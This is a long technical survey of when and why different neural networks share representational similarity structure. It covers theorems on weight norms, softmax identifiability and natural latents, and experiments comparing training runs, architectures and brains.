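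Small starting weights also make the course of learning predictable. Saxe and colleagues showed that a network learns a direction of strength $s$ in a time proportional to $\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is its small starting value, so a distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. In hierarchical data, the broad distinctions are the strongest, so the network separates animals from plants before birds from fish. Two networks that start with equally small weights should therefore pass through nearly the same similarity matrices in the same order.

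These exact solutions assume slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. Under those conditions, the smallest-weight solution also ties the hidden layer to behaviour, because the matrix of dot products among outputs is the square of the matrix among hidden vectors. Neuroscientists have found that similarity matrices in humans and monkeys resemble each other, and Saxe and colleagues speculate that both brains may come close to the most efficient solution of similar tasks.

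### Which solutions have a similarity matrix in common

*Not all solutions are created equal* describes every two-layer linear network that reaches the minimum training error, whatever its starting weights, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It distinguishes four sets of solutions, some of which contain others.

| Solutions | What they minimise besides training error | Hidden similarity matrix |
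|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the whole map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activities plus squared output weights | Unique, given the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Squared weights of both layers | Unique, given the training data |

The first two sets allow extreme freedom. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that make the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. The network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the task.

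Each of the last two sets has a unique similarity matrix, but these generally differ. They are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The table illustrates the difference for the copying network by comparing the original network, the version rescaled by $G$, and the network with the minimum representation norm for inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$.

| Network | $c$ to $a$ | $c$ to $b$ | $a$ to $b$ | Squared weights | Cost of input noise | Cost of weight noise |
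|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (minimum weight norm) | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5.64 |
| Rescaled by $G$ | 2.40 | 0.69 | 3.02 | 18.22 | 2.00 | 24.09 |
| Minimum representation norm | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 2.00 | 5.25 |

The first and third networks have the same neighbours and the same rank order of distances, but no uniform scaling turns one set of distances into the other. Even when two networks both have "small" solutions, we still need to know which quantity is small.

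The last two columns show when arbitrary representations put a network at a disadvantage. Noise added to the input passes through the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same in all three networks, so it increases their error by the same amount, proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$. Resistance to input noise can therefore favour one function over another, but not one way of splitting the same function between two layers. Generalisation error, the error on inputs outside the training set, also depends only on the product, so it cannot favour a particular split either.

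Noise in the weights behaves differently. A disturbance of $W_2$ is multiplied by the hidden activities, and a disturbance of $W_1$ passes through $W_2$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. This is the quantity that the minimum representation norm solutions minimise, so the networks that best withstand weight noise all share one similarity matrix. The rescaled network has both large activities and large output weights, and its cost is more than four times the minimum.

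*Not all solutions are created equal* tests whether these results carry over to nonlinear networks, but only in particular cases, because the full set of solutions is out of reach. The researchers trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then optimised one network so that its hidden activity vectors for 1,024 images together drew two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. In a separate test with eight random starts, they applied changes that preserve the function exactly on the training data: rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons with no effect on the output. All three made the networks more fragile under weight noise, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averages out between copies. Without noise, accuracy on new images did not change. The pattern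 matches the linear theory, but it comes from comparing a few constructed alternatives and doesn't prove that robust nonlinear networks must share a similarity matrix.

The analysis points to a problem with comparing networks by linear prediction, which scores how well one network's hidden vectors predict another's. In simulated pairs, this score depended mainly on what kind of solution each network was, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Arbitrary solutions often predicted economical ones well because they carry extra information about the input that economical ones discard.

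### Networks that predict by softmax

Most classifiers and language models are nonlinear, but their last step has a simple form that permits a proof. The network turns an input $x$ into a final hidden vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers. Each possible answer $y$, such as a class label or the next word, has an output vector $g(y)$ of the same length. The probability of an answer comes from a softmax, which makes the exponentials of the dot products add up to 1:

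$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give the same probabilities, their final hidden vectors are equal up to an invertible linear map. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the learned distribution determines it. Here, the distribution determines the vectors up to that map.

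The proof takes a few lines. Choose a reference answer $y_0$ and divide the probability of $y$ by the probability of $y_0$. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$. If a second model $(f',g')$ gives the same probabilities, then

$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

for every input and answer. Now take $M$ different answers and put the difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $L$, and those of the second model as the columns of $L'$. This gives $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then $f(x)=Af'(x)$ with $A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$, and $A$ is the same for every input.

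The diversity condition requires these matrices to be invertible, which takes at least $M+1$ possible answers. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses among about 50,000 word pieces. Its smallest version has a final vector of 768 numbers, so it needs only 769 possible answers. An image classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer would need 513 classes. If it has only ten, some directions of activity in that layer don't affect the probabilities, and two classifiers can differ in any way along those directions.

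Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the two models' representations are related by an invertible linear map. $G$ in the copying network was such a map, and it changed the nearest neighbour of $c$. Only relations that linear maps preserve must recur. If the step from $f(x_1)$ to $f(x_2)$ equals the step from $f(x_3)$ to $f(x_4)$ in one model, it does so in the other. The dot product of $f(x)$ with any difference between output vectors must also be the same in both models, but this relates inputs to answers rather than to one another. Distances and neighbours among inputs are guaranteed to recur only under some further constraint, such as a penalty on weights.

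Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches the ideal case, using CCA, which ignores linear maps and so fits the theorem. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional final vectors, the mean correlation between two networks rose close to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In networks that learned to match the top of a photograph to its bottom, similarity grew with the amount of data and with width, from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. This comparison fits the theory only loosely, because the theorem assumes final vectors with the same number of dimensions, which the four models don't have. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers.

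### When nearly the same predictions are not enough

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly the same probabilities give nearly the same representations. The usual measure of the gap between two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

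$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

They proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them and still have final hidden vectors that are far from any linear relation.

In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the output vectors of the answers are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and the hidden vector of each input lies close to the spoke of its correct answer. The second model has the spokes in a different order, and each cluster of inputs moves with its spoke. As all the spokes are lengthened, both models become almost certain of the same answer for every input, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The hidden vectors don't move, so the clusters stay in two different orders, and no linear map can turn one order into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated this, lengthening the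 spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

The identifiability proof fails here because it uses logarithms of probability ratios, in which a very unlikely answer matters as much as a likely one, whereas KL divergence weights each answer by its probability. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other, its log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but it adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. In a confident model, the unlikely answers, and the clusters of inputs along with them, can therefore be almost anywhere. The same construction yields two classifiers with training loss arbitrarily close to zero and unrelated representations.

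Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between models that does control representations. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. Its central term, for an answer $y$, is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The distance is the largest such term over the answers, together with matching terms that swap the roles of inputs and answers and a small penalty for differences in $\psi$. If it is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match up to permitted linear maps.

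The bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two-dimensional final vectors and about 0.00065 for 768-dimensional ones. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA correlation was only 0.55. The new distance between them was about 1.55, too large for the bound to apply. The KL divergence was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal, but the pair does show that networks with similar performance can arrange classes differently. A two-neuron layer also forces ten clusters onto a plane, where each can have only a few neighbours, and wider layers may allow less of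 this reordering.

A synthetic experiment gives some support to that hope, though it varied the width of the earlier layers and kept the final vector at two numbers. The networks classified points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. The researchers used twenty seeds per setting and kept only networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As the width rose from 16 to 256 neurons, the distance between models fell and varied less from pair to pair, and their representations became more alike. The theorem does not explain why training wider networks has this effect.

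### A proof of perfect alignment

So far the extra constraint has come from small weights or from exactly equal predictions. Ziyin and Chuang found another in the noise of ordinary training. Their target was the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models converge on one representation whatever their design or data. They proved an extreme version of it for a simple model, a deep linear network

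$$f(x)=M^O\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^I x$$

in which training adjusts only the $W$ matrices. The invertible matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay frozen and stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, in width and in their frozen matrices. Each may also see the data through its own invertible linear transformation $Z$, a crude model of two modalities such as pictures and captions. The theorem says that every trained layer of one network has the same matrix of dot products as every trained layer of the other, up to a constant factor, so that linear CKA is exactly 1.

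Most networks that minimise the error in this model do not align, since one can insert $G$ and $G^{-1}$ between any two layers without changing the output. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on a few examples at a time, singles out the aligned ones. To a first approximation, SGD with a finite step size minimises the error plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient. Ziyin and Chuang call this extra term entropic, by analogy with forces in physics that arise from randomness.

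Consider one hidden neuron. Multiply its incoming weights by $e^{\lambda}$ and its outgoing weights by $e^{-\lambda}$, which leaves the function alone. If the average squared gradients of the two sets of weights were $A$ and $B$, their sum becomes

$$e^{-2\lambda}A+e^{2\lambda}B$$

This has a single minimum, where the two parts are equal. With $A=16$ and $B=1$, for instance, the best choice is $e^{\lambda}=2$, and the sum falls from 17 to 8. Applying the same reasoning to every possible $G$ gives a condition on the whole layer. For two layers without frozen matrices it reads

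$$W_1\Sigma_xW_1^\top\;\propto\;W_2^\top\Sigma_\epsilon W_2$$

where $\Sigma_x$ describes how the inputs vary together and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ does the same for random noise in the target outputs. Together with the requirement that $W_2W_1$ be the right function, this determines the hidden similarity matrix up to scale. If the noise is equal and independent across outputs, the resulting matrix is proportional to the one that resistance to weight noise selects.

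This theorem is compatible with the earlier results, in which Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay among the things that destroy perfect alignment, because the two claims concern different classes of networks. Weight decay gives the same matrix to networks that see the same inputs in the same form. Suppose a second copying network receives the second coordinate of every input multiplied by 4 and must still output the original. Its smallest weights are $W_1=W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1/2)$, and its hidden vector for $(x_1,x_2)$ is $(x_1,2x_2)$. Input $c$ now lies 1.60 from $a$ and 1.08 from $b$, so its nearest neighbour is $b$, whereas in the first network it was $a$. Under the gradient condition, both networks would have the same hidden distances up to scale, because the transformation $Z$ drops out of the equations.

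The result also fails in five other cases: when training steps are vanishingly small, which removes the noise; when an invertible transformation is applied to the target outputs instead of the inputs; when training stalls before reaching the minimum; when the inputs contain information specific to one network; and when solutions are so sharply curved that SGD cannot settle in them at its step size. The proof also requires the leftover prediction errors to be independent of the input. Hardly any large model meets these conditions, because standard training includes weight decay, the networks are nonlinear, and their errors are larger on some inputs than on others.

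The theorem also predicts more agreement than people observe. If all trained layers had the same similarity matrix, linear CKA could not match layers by depth, yet it did so almost perfectly in Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers. Ziyin and Chuang themselves put the measured CKA between real models at about 0.2. Their proof is valuable mainly because it shows a mechanism by which training noise can remove a freedom that the task leaves open, without any pressure towards better performance.

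### Natural latents

The last theorem does not involve networks or weights. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same probabilistic predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and the two latents may be quite different. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he has chosen.

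Two conditions settle the question. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine the latent's value. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are independent.

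If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so everything they share must pass through it, including Alice's latent, which each part determines. If her latent is not redundant, meaning that at least one part does not determine it, there is no guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, and Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part determines it.

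The theorem still gives a bound when its two conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The bounds get weaker as the number of observables grows, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations.

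Natural latents do not always exist. For example, two bits have no exact natural latent if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they agree three times out of four. Neither bit determines anything about the other for certain, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the bits are correlated. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and the parts are independent once that quantity is fixed.

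Half of the argument applies directly to a trained predictor, such as a language model that reads the first half of a page and predicts the second. If its predictions were perfect, its internal state would have to contain everything in the first half that bears on the second, so it would mediate between the two halves. If the page's language can also be identified from either half alone, then the state of every perfect predictor must determine the language, whatever its architecture or seed. The language is not itself a natural latent here, because the halves also share a topic and a style, but it only has to be redundant for the argument to hold.

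This guarantee covers the information in the states but not its geometry. One state may encode the language along a single direction and another through a complicated combination of neurons, and the distances between inputs may be unrelated across the two. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but any one-to-one relabelling satisfies that. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents as intermediate steps, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an unproven intuition. Their error bounds also assume that the two agents agree exactly about the observables, which two trained networks never quite do.

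## Repeated training runs of the same network

The proofs cover simplified models or idealised training, so experiments are needed to show whether ordinary networks share relational structure. The most direct experiment is to train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, then give every run the same inputs, compute a similarity matrix for a chosen layer in each, and correlate the matrices of every pair of runs. A high correlation is evidence that a structure recurs among networks with the same architecture, data and objective.

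### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Ten runs make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence, because each run appears in nine of them. Suppose nine runs agree with one another at a correlation of 0.80, while the tenth agrees with each of them at only 0.30. The mean over all pairs is 0.70. If the 45 scores were independent, the standard error of this mean (its typical error as an estimate for new runs) would be about 0.03.

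The jackknife gives a more honest figure. It leaves out one run at a time and recomputes the mean from the remaining 36 pairs. Without the odd run the mean is 0.80, and without any one of the others it is 0.69. If $\bar r_{(i)}$ is the mean without run $i$, and $\bar r$ is the average of these $n$ means, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar r_{(i)}-\bar r\big)^2}$$

This comes to 0.10, more than three times the naive figure.

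*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the largest models had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A researcher with only three or four seeds could easily miss such a run, or include one without knowing it was unusual.

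### Colour categories and four input codes

Researchers compared networks in this way long before deep learning became common. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) did so in *How Can I Know What You Think?* as part of a philosophical dispute over whether states of different networks can have the same content. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of each sample's light at a range of wavelengths.

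They presented the samples in four codes, which they likened to the senses of four different species. The "real" code gave each sample as 12 decimal numbers. The binary code wrote the same measurements as 96 zeros and ones, and the Gaussian code turned each measurement into a bump of activity across five input units. The sequential code gave only the three digits of the sample's position in the list. The list was in order of colour, so the position still carried some information about the sample's colour.

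For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random weights, each with three hidden units. For each network, they computed the distance between the hidden vectors of every pair of samples, then correlated these distances across networks, an early form of RSA. The correlation between networks with the same code was always above 0.87. Networks with the binary, real and Gaussian codes also correlated above 0.8 with one another. Networks with the sequential code matched the others somewhat less well.

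Some of the agreement between codes may have come from the inputs. The distances among samples in the real and Gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the rest.

In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used only the real code, now with all 61 measurements, and a variant of the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each code. Among ten more networks with five hidden units, the average correlation was 0.929 for the real code and 0.944 for the sequential one. The hidden distances correlated with the input distances at only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the geometry of their inputs.

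Distances recurred almost perfectly across seeds and sizes, but in this experiment the correlation between networks trained on different input codes was now only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for the lower correlation.

High correlations can also come from the categories alone. For example, two networks might sort inputs into the same five equal-sized categories, with distances between inputs averaging 1 within a category and 3 between categories. If individual distances vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently in each network, the two lists of distances would correlate at about 0.88, although the networks agree only on which inputs belong together. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all learned the same five categories, so this probably accounts for part of their agreement.

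### Image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested whether individual units recur across four image classifiers. They paired each unit with its best match in another network, which lets several units share a partner, and also looked for the best one-to-one assignment. Most units that had a strong match got the same partner either way. Where the two methods differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same filters at every position in the image).

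To check whether correlation had missed nonlinear relationships, Li et al. (2015) repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They also predicted each unit in one network from a small group of units in the other, and concluded that groups of units in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces even though the individual units differ. Distances may still differ between the networks, because the units in one group may be a general linear mixture of those in the other rather than a rotation. The published matches are mainly for one pair of networks, so they are weak evidence about how much agreement varies between runs.

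Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers and found that, under CKA, a layer is usually more similar to its counterpart in another run than to that run's other layers. But even when the counterpart is the best match, the two layers can be quite different.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer and colleagues (2020) found significant differences between networks that varied only in their random seed, across different architectures, training sets and distance measures. The differences were comparable in size to those between networks trained on images with different statistics. A researcher who trains one network on each of two datasets could therefore mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the data.

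The relations among the categories' average activation vectors were much the same across runs, and most of the differences came from the relations among individual images within each category. The same thing happens in the five-category example above, where a high overall score hides disagreement about individual items. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the runs more consistent but did not remove the differences.

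Mehrer and colleagues also found that consistency between runs fell during training as performance on the task improved. One plausible reason is that untrained networks inherit much of their geometry from the inputs, so they start out similar, and training then changes each one differently.

### Controls with untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are still random. Any structure the two share must come from the inputs, the architecture or the way the researcher processes the activations. Some of the most detailed work on this control compares networks with human brains instead of with each other, but the same reasoning applies to both.

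*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used a small image classifier, with five seeds per condition, and compared its first-layer similarity matrices to brain scans of three people who had viewed the same 720 photographs. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, the average correlation was 0.053 for untrained networks and 0.022 for networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method. These correlations are tiny, but one person's matrix correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.051. Leutenegger concluded that architecture mattered more than learning for the match with early visual cortex.

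Average image brightness accounts for a good part of the untrained network's score. According to *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), a similarity matrix based only on each image's average brightness scored 0.054. Removing the effect of brightness from both the brain's matrix and the untrained network's reduced the network's correlation from 0.053 to 0.026.

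Leutenegger has since withdrawn the central claim about V1. Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces the untrained network's lead to how the original analysis normalised the data. That analysis measured the distance between two images by correlating their activation patterns across units. If some units respond strongly to every image and others weakly, all the patterns share a profile. How closely a pattern follows this profile depends largely on how strongly the image drives the network, so the distances mostly reflect overall response strength. Distances computed from brain responses are affected in the same way.

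Standardising each unit (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) turned the untrained network's lead of 0.030 into a deficit of 0.011. Leutenegger then ran 28 distinct analyses, covering all combinations of several reasonable choices about units, distances and brain data. The untrained network was reliably ahead in five, reliably behind in nine and indistinguishable in fourteen. In a second dataset, with eight people, it was ahead in none of the 28 when the brain data had their standard normalisation. When the common profile was left in the brain data, the untrained network led in all eight people, as Leutenegger had predicted before running the analysis.

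Another analysis fitted a regression from the network's activations to the brain responses. The trained network predicted the responses better than the untrained one in both datasets, and for all five seeds in the first. The number of runs again limits the evidence. Five differences have only 32 possible combinations of signs, so even a unanimous result has a one-sided p-value of at least 1/32, about 0.03. Leutenegger had planned the test to detect a lead for the untrained network, and therefore reports the trained network's lead only as an observation. A simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted the brain responses better than any of the networks did.

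An untrained network can predict brain responses as well overall as a trained one, yet capture different patterns in them. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found this in some cases when they compared trained and untrained versions of four image networks. They used eight people's responses to 515 images, each shown several times, to identify the patterns across the visual cortex that recurred when a person saw the same image again. They then checked which of these patterns they could recover from each version of each network.

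Comparisons between training runs need the same controls. Researchers should report how well untrained copies of the network agree with one another, and how well a simple property of the inputs, such as brightness or sentence length, reproduces the similarity matrices. They should also say whether they centred each unit, since RSA with correlation distance, unlike linear CKA, does not do this automatically.

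### Language models

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, a study of how adults learn a new language, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer GPTs on an artificial language and compared them across seeds. One group of models learned to predict the next word, and another learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Each group had ten seeds, giving 45 pairs of runs per group.

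| Model | Average correlation between runs, layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Judges grammar, with correct answers supplied | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Judges grammar, with rewards only | 0.733 | 0.695 |

These correlations are well below 1 but much higher than those between models with different objectives. The similarity matrices of a next-word model and a grammar model correlated at only about 0.08 in both layers, although the architecture was the same and the sentences came from the same language. Agreement across seeds is therefore a poor predictor of agreement across objectives.

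Yang and colleagues also correlated each run's similarity matrices with the brain activity of 102 people learning the language, and mapped where in the brain each run matched most strongly. The average correlation between runs' maps was about 0.87 for the next-word models but only about 0.11 to 0.13 for the grammar models, even though the grammar models' similarity matrices agreed slightly better across seeds.

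Two training runs of the same network can correlate strongly with each other and still differ in how well they match a third system. If two runs correlate at 0.76 and the first correlates with a brain region at 0.10, the second run's correlation with that region could be anything from −0.57 to 0.72. A weak match with an outside system can easily depend on structure that the runs do not share, so a study that compares a single run with a brain, or with another kind of network, might get a different result from another seed.

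The models in *PolyPythias* are much larger and learned from ordinary text. Van der Wal and colleagues varied both the models' starting weights and the composition of their training batches. They describe the representations as similar across seeds, but their evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. The probes covered seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and working out what a pronoun refers to. Among models of the same size, probe accuracy was similar for every seed.

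Runs with similar probe accuracy make similar information available, but the geometry of their representations may still differ. For example, a linear classifier could draw the same distinctions in the copying network and its rescaled version, although their nearest neighbours differ. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces that the probes used at successive checkpoints (saved copies) of the same run. These angles fell to about 20 degrees late in training. They indicate how much each run was still changing, but they don't measure how similar different runs are.

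The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between seeds reached about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps and then settled at about 0.5. Each figure comes from comparing a model with the one trained from seed 0, so an unusual seed 0 would affect every comparison.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the predictions of the same family of models in more detail. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and measured the KL divergence between the runs' predictions for the next word piece, over 4,662 pieces of text. The runs began with nearly uniform predictions, which became sharply more similar between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as the models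 began to use context, the predictions diverged sharply. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The models got better at predicting the text even as their predictions diverged. Suppose the correct next word is "river", and two models both give it a probability of 10 per cent because both rely on word frequencies. Later, both give it 30 per cent, but one puts most of the remaining probability on "road" and the other on "wall".

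Runs came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they ended further apart than they had been before training. An average over ordinary text would hide this because common words would dominate it. The result for the largest models needs some caution, since the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues chose include seed 3, one of the two outlier runs at that size in *PolyPythias*, which contributes to four of the ten pairs.

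These studies of larger models measure outputs and available information. They don't compare similarity matrices between runs, as Yang and colleagues did for their small GPTs, so they don't show whether the larger models share neighbours or distances across seeds.

### Training networks to agree

One way to try to make separate networks agree more is to add a similarity score to the training objective. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, tried this with networks that decode which movement a person is imagining from electrical activity on the scalp. They wanted agreement between people rather than between training runs, so they built a similarity matrix of the imagined movements for each person and tried to make the network give these matrices the same structure in everyone.

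They trained the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error, CKA measures similarity between people, and $\lambda$ controls how much similarity counts. They used four values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 30, with three seeds each. CKA within the training batches rose during training, so the network was responding to the new objective. But on new data, average agreement between people's similarity matrices fell from 0.153 with $\lambda=0$ to 0.135 with $\lambda=30$.

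Comparing agreement with a noise ceiling would have made the result look like a success. Researchers often use this ceiling, an estimate of the best agreement the data allow, because brain recordings are noisy. The gap between agreement and the ceiling shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074 as the matrices became less reliable.

The choice of seed accounted for 57 to 69 per cent of the variation in the similarity measures across these twelve runs. With $\lambda=0$, the noise ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 depending on the seed alone, a spread nearly three times the average drop that Notaro and colleagues saw between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=30$. With one run per setting, they could have found almost any effect of $\lambda$. The experiment used only three seeds and weak decoders of noisy signals (24.8 per cent accuracy, where chance is 20), so it does not rule out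 that similarity training would work better elsewhere.

Even if the training had raised agreement on new data, it would not have shown that the networks use the shared structure, because the similarity matrix also reflects activity that has no effect on the output. Training networks from another hundred seeds would not show this either, since it could only confirm that the structure recurs.

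## Networks with different architectures, data or objectives

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, small GPTs trained from different seeds agreed well, but models trained for different objectives had almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. Larger networks might behave differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that as networks grow, they converge on one representation even when they differ in architecture, objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as pictures or text), and that this representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same events.

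### The case for convergence in 2024

A vision model and a language model cannot take the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia together with their captions. The vision model processes the images, the language model processes the captions, and each produces a table with one row per image–caption pair. Their score resembles the Jaccard neighbour score, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$ instead of by the size of the two sets combined:

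$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

with $k=10$. Huh and colleagues call it mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, although it doesn't require two items to be each other's neighbours. It is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common, so "neighbour overlap" is a clearer name. Nobody knows in advance which layers ought to match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

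The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, had the highest overlap, which fell after further training to classify photographs. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak models did.

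The agreement was still small. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, which means the two shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 of a neighbour. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations of different networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Training also favours simple solutions, and the paper proposes that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

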